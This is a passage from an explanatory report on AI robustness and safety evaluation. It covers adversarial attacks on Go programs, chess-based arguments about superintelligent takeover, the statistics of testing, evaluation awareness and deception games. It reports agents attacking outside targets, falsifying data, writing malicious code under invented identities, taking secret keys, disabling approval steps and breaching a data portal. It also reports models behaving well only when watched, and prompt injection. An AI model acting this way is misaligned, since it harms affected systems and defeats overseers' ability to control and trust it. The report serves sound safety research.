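Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. The copy doesn't set the trap, so the program doesn't lose the games that would correct its evaluations. Search offers limited protection because it uses the same mistaken evaluations to decide which moves to examine. This would explain why several separately trained programs share the weakness, and why a small number of ring positions was enough to stop the original adversary.

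KataGo kept losing to new rings of stones even after it had seen many others. The later attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn from a short explanation to capture the inner group before losing the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

### Results from other games

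In small games that computers have solved, researchers can check every move a program makes. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and try to avoid a poisoned corner. In Connect Four, the program chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. The solver ranks quicker wins higher, so some of these mistakes may not have affected the result. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, the Chomp program chose correctly only 47% of the time.

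When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program played all 60 games perfectly on that Chomp board. So the network could learn the right moves, but ordinary self-play had not taught them. This supports the self-play explanation for Go, although the programs were small. The remedy also needs a solver, which nobody has for full-sized Go. In Connect Four, the same remedy raised the score only to 84.9%, and the program still didn't play a perfect game.

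Programs for bigger games have similar weaknesses. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports on programs for competitive Pokémon battles. The best one won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it after enough games. Opponents trained to exploit the four strongest programs won about 100% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training programs for the fighting game Street Fighter against a varied set of opponents made them harder to exploit, but they could still be exploited.

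The most encouraging result comes from the bluffing game Liar's Poker. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to exploit an early version of the program Solly won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions, they won only about 0.25. Self-play removed much of the weakness in that game, at least as far as these opponents could detect.

Researchers are also changing self-play itself. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) keeps each learner close to the average of its own past strategies, to stop two learners from cycling through the same strategies as they can in Coin Toss. In Connect Four and Othello, this made programs harder to exploit than training without this constraint or training that kept learners close to a fixed strategy. The advantage appeared only in games where ordinary self-play cycles, so the method may not help with a blind spot like the ring.

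The evidence is weaker for chess engines. Stockfish and Leela both gave inconsistent scores to equivalent positions, so both make errors, but the errors may be too small for an opponent to turn into a win.

### Would an open environment be harder?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that if developers can't make a program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications. One reason to agree is that an open environment allows more kinds of attack. A Go player can't take away the opponent's legal moves, but a computer administrator can withdraw an AI agent's access to a tool.

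*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested this kind of attack in small poker games and on grids. In a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, the fleeing agent averaged a reward of 0.70. Removing moves at random lowered this to 0.04, and an attacker that learned which moves to remove lowered it to −0.58. Always removing the same move had almost no effect, because the agent found another route. These games are tiny, and the attacker had direct control over the environment, which few real attackers would have.

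An attack can also happen without a malicious person. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers often use one AI system to grade another during training. The system being trained acts as an adversary when it learns to exploit flaws in the grader.

There are also good reasons to doubt the inference. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo that never changed. A company can keep its model private, limit how often people use it, watch for suspicious behaviour and update the model after an attack. These measures offer only partial protection, since many companies publish their models' weights, and Pelrine beat a program that the team had no special access to. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs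 it had not been trained against. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Many systems also have no opponent. A warehouse robot meets strange situations by chance, and it may run for a very long time before it meets the worst one. Average performance may be a reasonable guide for such a system. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring until they trained a program to look for weaknesses. KataGo's record suggests that when a system faces determined attackers, years of good results are weak evidence about its worst case.

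General-purpose models may fail in different ways from KataGo. A developer can warn a language model about a trap in plain words, which is impossible with KataGo. But a language model can also make illegal moves, which KataGo's software prevents. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that generate chess moves as a sequence, in which the attacker chooses legal moves that make an illegal reply more likely.

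Experiments on language models have so far followed a similar pattern to those on Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. Three established methods of getting a model to produce harmful answers succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model and 7% to 25% of the time against the trained defender, even though they could adapt to the defender.

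*AutoDojo* (2026) studies attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Filters that look for malicious text have the same difficulty as KataGo's defences, because the attacker can see which attempts get through and adjust. The most robust defences restrict where the agent can get the information it uses in its actions, so a hidden instruction may have no effect even if the agent fails to recognise it. The designers of an open system can also require a person's approval for risky actions or have the agent stop when it is unsure, whereas a Go program has to answer every legal move its opponent makes.

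## Does superhuman chess show what superhuman AI could do in the world?

The ring attack on KataGo is unusual, because people nearly always lose to a far stronger program. Some writers on AI risk conclude from this that if people can't beat a chess engine, they shouldn't expect to beat a machine that is as far ahead of them at planning in the real world.

### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that it is possible to predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without being able to predict the actions. He is too weak at chess to tell Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he can predict that Kasparov will win a game between them. He compares this to getting a lift to the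 airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but knows where the car will end up, provided that the driver wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

A commenter replied that this is not strange, since a thermostat works the same way. Anyone can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat corrects for whatever would change the temperature. A strong chess player similarly adjusts to whatever the opponent does.

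Applied to AI, the argument has two premises:

1. If one side is far more skilled than the other, the result is predictable.
2. Practical contests, such as those over money, technology or military power, reward the same kind of skill.

If both are true, an AI far better than people at planning would win such contests, even if nobody could say how.

Chess ratings quantify the first premise. A lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so 400 points mean 10 to 1 and 800 points mean 100 to 1. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish more than 800 points above the human record. Upsets are still possible at 100 to 1. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a win by a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, over Andrey Esipenko, an elite grandmaster rated roughly 800 points higher. The premise therefore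 holds more firmly for a long series of games than for a single decisive one.

KataGo's losses are a more serious problem, because in that case the weaker player wins nearly every time. Yudkowsky has a partial answer in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a story about a club player who insists that nobody is really better than he is. Another character concedes that a chess master has weaknesses, but says that other masters might find them and the club player would not. This fits Go quite well, since people learned the ring attack from a program. The Go example also suggests that people facing a superior AI could find its weaknesses with the help of other AI systems.

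### Where extra skill stops paying

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a task might leave little room to do better than humans. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well.

*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, acknowledges that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is also a draw with best play, but people still make losing mistakes, so a better player can beat them. Extra skill stops helping only against an opponent who no longer makes such mistakes. Chess engines may be approaching this point against one another. AlphaZero and Stockfish, for example, drew 839 of their 1,000 games.

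The value of skill therefore depends on the opponent as well as the game. People make plenty of mistakes in chess, and presumably in business and war, which have far more possible moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that when people play chess in a real room, they can also act outside the rules. A player could bribe the referee, drug the opponent or switch pieces while nobody is looking. These extra options give a clever planner more ways to win, but the weaker side has them too, and an amateur who can't beat Stockfish can unplug the computer.

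### Chess with missing pieces

Real-world contests also rarely start even. Chess players have long made up for differences in skill by giving *odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tested the argument by playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. Titotal's rating is about 1100, which would give roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible, because even exchanges increased the relative lead. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a 30% lead. After each side had lost its bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18, a 50% lead. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, each side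 won two games. When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought there was little point in discussing the details of such a fight. Titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar argument by calculation. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play at about 1500, and a grandmaster should beat it easily.

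In the comments on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one reader objected that a proper test would need an engine trained for games with missing pieces. Stockfish rates each move by how it fares against strong replies. When it starts a queen down, every move loses by that standard, so the ratings do little to favor the complicated lines in which a person might go wrong.

Volunteers from the Leela project have since built such engines. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, links an early match to a setting called "contempt", which leads the program to take risks and keep the position tense against an opponent assumed to be weaker. The table gives some later results. They come from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), from The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), and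 from posts by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, in the forum threads *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Engine starts without | Human opponent | Human's time, plus extra per move | Points, engine–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
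| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world number 2 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of about 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen (opponent starts without a knight) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |
| Queen | Players rated above 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | 1 min | 363–83 |

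Extra time helps humans a great deal in odds games. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds people play about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz, and that in slow chess the match would be even for a human rated about 2400 at rook odds or 2600 at knight odds. At queen odds, even one extra second per move lets the best players come out ahead. Uri Blass pointed out in the thread about Benjamin that one-minute games also partly test how fast people can move a mouse.

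Titotal's general point still holds, since an engine with only a king can't win. But how big the handicap has to be depends heavily on the engine. A casual player beat Stockfish at queen odds in 2023. By late 2025, a person needed to be close to International Master strength, one title below grandmaster, to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. A safety margin based on Stockfish would have been much too small for Leela.

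An advantage is also worth less to people who can't use it well. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The same presumably applies to advantages outside chess, such as a larger army or budget.

### Hidden facts and chaos

Good planning may not make up for missing information. A driver who is new to a city may plan well and still miss a flight. In practical contests, rivals keep their plans secret, and important facts may be unknown to everyone. Programs such as Obscuro can cope with hidden information in games, but they know the rules of the game they are playing.

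One reply is that a better planner is also better at finding things out, and the tiger problem partly supports this. Listening sensibly before opening a door turns an expected loss into a gain. But greater intelligence doesn't make the tiger easier to hear, and even the best possible agent earns far less than one that could see through the doors.

*Chaotic* systems are hard to predict even with very good measurements, because small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather forecasts, which after about ten days are less accurate than the average weather for that time of year. If the error in a forecast doubled every day and the forecast became useless once the error was 1,000 times its original size, the forecast would last about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would add only another ten. Quantum uncertainty eventually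 prevents any further improvement.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They accept that intelligence can still be useful in such cases, since averages are often predictable, as with climate. They also accept that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that even if prediction has a limit, people aren't necessarily close to it. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. For example, an airline that can't forecast next month's storms can still keep spare aircraft.

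A competitor needs only to forecast better than its rivals, but whether a small edge is enough depends on how often they compete. Suppose the better forecaster has a 55% chance of winning each bet against a rival. It then has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 bets, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. This argument is therefore convincing for trading or advertising, where a company makes many small decisions. It is much less convincing for a coup or a war, which an AI might get to attempt only once.

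### Experiments and resources

People also learn by trying things, and intelligence can't make a crop grow or a patient recover any sooner. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of asking an advanced AI to design a fusion power plant. The AI would probably start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and work out which experiments to do next. It would still have to do those experiments, though they might be better than ours.

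The answer in Yudkowsky's story is that people have often taken decades to think of inventions that were already possible. The story also gives examples of AI making experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold's predictions can substitute for laborious measurements of proteins, and when researchers used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria, some worked on the first try.

AlphaFold shows that prediction can replace some experiments, but it had to learn from decades of laboratory work. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many new experiments an AI would need. Suppose a project takes ten years, with one year spent thinking and nine spent on experiments done one after another. An AI that thinks instantly saves one year. If it also needs only half as many experiments, the project takes four and a half years. Running experiments in parallel would save more time but require more laboratories.

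An AI may lack laboratories and everything else it needs. Titotal argues that if people discovered a hostile AI early, it would still depend on them for electricity and computers, while they could use every army in the world against it. They might also have help from AI systems that are less intelligent but easier to control. Titotal admits that the real world offers secrecy, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. One commenter objected that an intelligent AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning. In that case, people's greater resources, like an extra queen in chess, wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't know they were in a conflict.

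In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the view of AI as a separate species competing with humanity. If they are right, people keep control of the resources, and the odds matches are a poor analogy.

### What would settle the dispute

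People who accept the argument from chess need to show that AI can become much more intelligent than people, that the contests that matter still reward skill well above the human level, and that an AI could get the necessary resources before anyone stopped it. Their opponents need to show that people would notice a threat in time and make good use of their advantages, or that the limits of intelligence are close to what people can already do, rather than merely that limits exist.

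Recent results bear mostly on the first of these points. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, shows that mathematics had plenty of room for results beyond the best human work, though a proof needs no laboratory and has no opponent. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 supports the view that AI can learn from fewer experiments than people need, at least when each experiment is quick and gives a clear result. Computer security is closer to a practical contest. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, although nobody was defending it.

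There is less evidence about resources. In 2025, customers in Andon Labs' trials persuaded AI shopkeepers to give them discounts and free stock, even though the models knew far more than any customer about most subjects. Newer models ran the shops better, but running a small shop that its owners can close at any time is very different from the contest that worries Yudkowsky.

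## What a safety test in a closed environment shows

Andon Labs found out how its AI shopkeepers would behave by opening the shops. Few people would want to learn about a hospital's AI system that way, so companies test models in settings they control before releasing them. All these tests rely on the same inference: the system behaved well in these cases, so it will behave well in use. The inference assumes that:

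1. the test cases resemble the situations that come up in use;
2. the system acts the same way when someone is testing it;
3. the graders recognise a failure when they see one;
4. the harness, including the tools, instructions and safeguards, is the same as in use.

A chess match meets these conditions almost automatically. A test game has the same starting position and rules as any other game, so it is a fair sample of the task. The program has no information about why the game is being played, and the result is clear. The one exception is that the test opponents may not represent those the program will face later. The Go program KataGo, for example, lost to opponents specially trained to beat it.

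### What a clean record proves

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that chance is about 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

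If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures daily.

| Independent trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, and a system that never fails would produce the same clean record as one that rarely does. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. At a million uses a day, it would then fail about 100 times a day.

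A small test can miss a real problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research used to check whether models would falsify data. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

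The trials also have to be independent. Suppose evaluators run each of 30 scenarios 100 times. They have 3,000 results, but if the system does much the same thing in every run of a scenario, they have tested only 30 situations. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Graders who miss failures also weaken the result. If they recognise only half of them, zero recorded failures in 3,000 trials puts an upper limit of 0.2% on the true failure rate.

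The calculation also covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind nobody thought to test, and the system fails at half of these. It could pass any number of trials and still fail 5,000 times a day. In an open environment, nobody can list all the kinds of request, so running more trials doesn't fix this.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026. Six days later it added a warning that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

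### How closely the cases resemble use

Many safety tests are deliberately unlike ordinary use. OpenAI builds several of its tests from difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. This is a sensible way to compare models, because a failure that turns up once in 100,000 ordinary conversations might turn up once in ten difficult ones. But the test doesn't measure how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, and its failure rate may be much higher.

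Scores can also fall sharply when the test cases change. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version based on flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the older ones in training.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same problem for safety. Both examined whether a model stuck on a hard computer-security exercise would attack something outside it to make progress. OpenAI used the most difficult problems from ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer on a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

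The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its own version. It gave Astra difficult simulated exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. (Other language models played the part of the internet, so no real project was affected.)

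OpenAI had designed its test after the "Hugging Face incident", in which earlier models working on hard ExploitGym problems had misbehaved seriously. Astra's perfect result on this test is good evidence that OpenAI reduced that particular behaviour, since Sol failed so often on the same problems. But the result did not predict how Astra would behave when the temptation looked different.

Changes to the harness also affect safety results, as they did scores on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's simulated offices, models handled email, purchases and project files, and graders looked for outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced such an outcome in 18.8% of tasks. When OpenAI added the instructions its products normally include, which tell the model when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. For Astra it fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A company that builds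 its own product on Sol without those instructions should expect a rate closer to 18.8% than to 8.0%.

Evaluators don't yet have a standard way to measure how realistic a simulated setting is. Li and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have well-established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on checking how accurately it represents what it simulates.

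### A simulated company network

A good recent example of a partly closed test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute uses to measure how well models can hack. As in a game, the institute fixed the network in advance and could run the same attack again from the start, but nobody listed the ways to win. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had not deliberately planted any route in.

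GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts these results with April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a much smaller, weakly defended network.

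This test measures what the models *can* do. One success is enough to prove an ability, while a failure may only mean that the model needed better tools or another attempt. The range results are therefore strong evidence that both Astra models can break into this network without human help. Tests of what models *will* do have the opposite weakness, because one failure disproves the claim that a system always behaves well, while a success does little to prove it.

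The results are weaker evidence about other networks. If the 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra were independent, its true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But it attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the sample size is one for estimating how often it would succeed against other networks, such as a bank's or a hospital's.

The attack was also easier because nobody was defending the network. A real security team might notice a series of strange logins and cut off the intruder's access, so a human attacker has to avoid detection, while a model on the range did not. Separate tests by the security company Irregular suggest that this difference matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of evasion tasks, against 51% for Sol. Irregular also found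 that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so their successes don't show how often they would have got in without the extra access. That access probably wasn't enough by itself, because Sol never succeeded, assuming it had the same access. Running the corrected version would settle the question fairly cheaply, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

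The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This makes sense for measuring ability, since refusals would have hidden what the models can do, and criminals may find ways around the safeguards. But the test doesn't estimate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

In one respect the test may understate the danger, because Zero Energy was a hardened network and many companies have weaker ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems reasonable despite the reservations about defenders and the setup error, because companies need time to improve their security and the ability to complete such an attack is only months old.

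### When a model recognises a test

A chess program plays the same way in a test match as in any other game, but a language model may notice that its situation looks artificial. Nolan (October 2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about this.

Researchers usually measure this *evaluation awareness* by looking for signs of it in a model's written reasoning. The rates below come from OpenAI and from Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage. The simulation replays real coding tasks from inside OpenAI.

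| Setting | Model | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Real internal coding work | Several models | 0.76% |
| OpenAI's simulation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulation of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

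OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about the same on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which makes test results a weaker guide to its behavior in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the test runs, the evaluators measure a failure rate of 1%. If a later version suspects a test in 90% of runs, they measure 0.2%. The later version looks five times safer, but both misbehave about 2% of the time in real use, where they rarely suspect a test.

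For this reason Mowshowitz argues that when a more aware model gets the same scores as its predecessor, its real behaviour may have become worse. That would follow if awareness generally makes models behave better, and Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiments provide some evidence that beliefs about grading change what models do. But awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger.

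The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra. It also points out that models from other companies have mistaken a real environment for a simulation and then gone beyond their instructions. A model that behaves badly only in simulations is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from real environments.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is one case of what OpenAI calls *metagaming*. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI recommends treating results affected by metagaming like results on questions the model had already seen in training.

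Discarding the affected runs partly solves the problem. When OpenAI looked only at simulated tasks in which neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious failures than Sol. So Astra's advantage probably doesn't come only from noticing more tests. But this check can't remove cases in which a model noticed the test and didn't write that down. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because there was so much awareness and only three days for testing.

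### Games as safety tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a set of small grid-based games built specifically to test safety. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward depends only on how quickly it reaches the goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, also takes off points for trapping the box. Standard learning agents earned nearly the highest possible reward but did badly on the hidden score.

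Another of these worlds was a test for a simple version of evaluation awareness. A supervisor was present in half of the rounds and penalised agents for taking a forbidden shortcut. The agents learned to take it only when the supervisor was away.

These games were useful because the designers knew exactly what counted as a failure, and anyone could repeat the experiment. They showed that a learning method could go wrong in a certain way, but couldn't show that a method was safe where nobody can write a score that counts every kind of damage.

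Hidden-role games test a more complicated behaviour. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill a villager each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to eliminate someone, so the werewolves have to lie to survive. Blood on the Clocktower has the same basic structure, with a Demon who leads the evil team and kills at night, but every player also has a special role. Some roles give players information, which may be false.

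For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 on 386 games of Clocktower between language models. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. It finished about 430 rating points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 92% of the games between them.

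In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who is evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse them. The village executed the teammate. A good player who could identify the dead then confirmed that the teammate had been evil, which made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. The village trusted the Demon until the evil team won.

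In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good team had a Saint, whose execution would lose them the game at once. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player would become the new Demon if the first died. That player joined the calls for the Demon's execution and proposed that the village execute the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint agreed because it expected the Demon's execution to end the game.

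These games show that current models can coordinate a deception among several agents and adapt it as new information arrives. That matters to any safety argument that assumes they can't. Patel's ratings don't measure lying alone, though, because a model also gains points by exposing the other team's lies.

These tests also don't show whether a model will lie when the rules forbid it. The evil team in Clocktower has to deceive people, and everyone at the table has agreed to this. Few people would distrust an accountant for bluffing well at poker. A player who refused to lie would be bad at Clocktower, but might be just as likely as the other players to lie at work.

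Patel doesn't measure whether behaviour in the game carries over to other tasks, and general skill at games often doesn't. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. A direct test would rank many models by how well they lie in Clocktower and by how often they mislead users in ordinary work, then compare the two rankings. GPT-6 Astra is one counterexample to a simple link. It was the best player in Patel's games, yet in OpenAI's tests it misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and, when its search tool was unavailable, failed to mention this about a tenth as often.

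Two studies have measured related kinds of transfer. In the first, *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had language models play a similar game of hidden killers. They trained simple detectors on the internal activity of models that had been told to pretend to be dishonest, and the detectors also worked well on lies in the game. The two kinds of lying therefore seem to have something in common inside the model, but this doesn't show that a model that tells one kind of lie will tell the other.

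In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time. The effect nearly disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was the same. The experiment used code, so it is only indirect evidence about games, but it suggests that what a model learns depends on whether the user asked for the behaviour, and that practising deception in a game that openly calls for it may be less harmful than practising it on an unsuspecting user.

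### Failures in use

Failures in use involve real people and systems, so nobody has to ask whether the situation was realistic. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't learn of this until September, Information Age reported that November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many failures nobody noticed or published. Nineteen failures in 10,000 tasks would be far more worrying than nineteen in ten billion. For the same reason, a rise in published cases might mean that agents had become worse, that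 people were using them more, or that OpenAI had started looking harder.

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to the model being too eager to finish the task and assuming that it may do anything nobody has clearly forbidden. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation permitted this. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and deal with failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected systems and switched off the approval step.

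Unlike a chess program, an agent on a company's computers can do many things that nobody has approved or thought to forbid, and testers will think of only some of them.

### Tests built from real use

Testers can get more representative cases by taking them from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent actual use and are easy to recognise as tests. They start with conversations between users and an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. Graders can then count how often these replies contain a given kind of misbehaviour.

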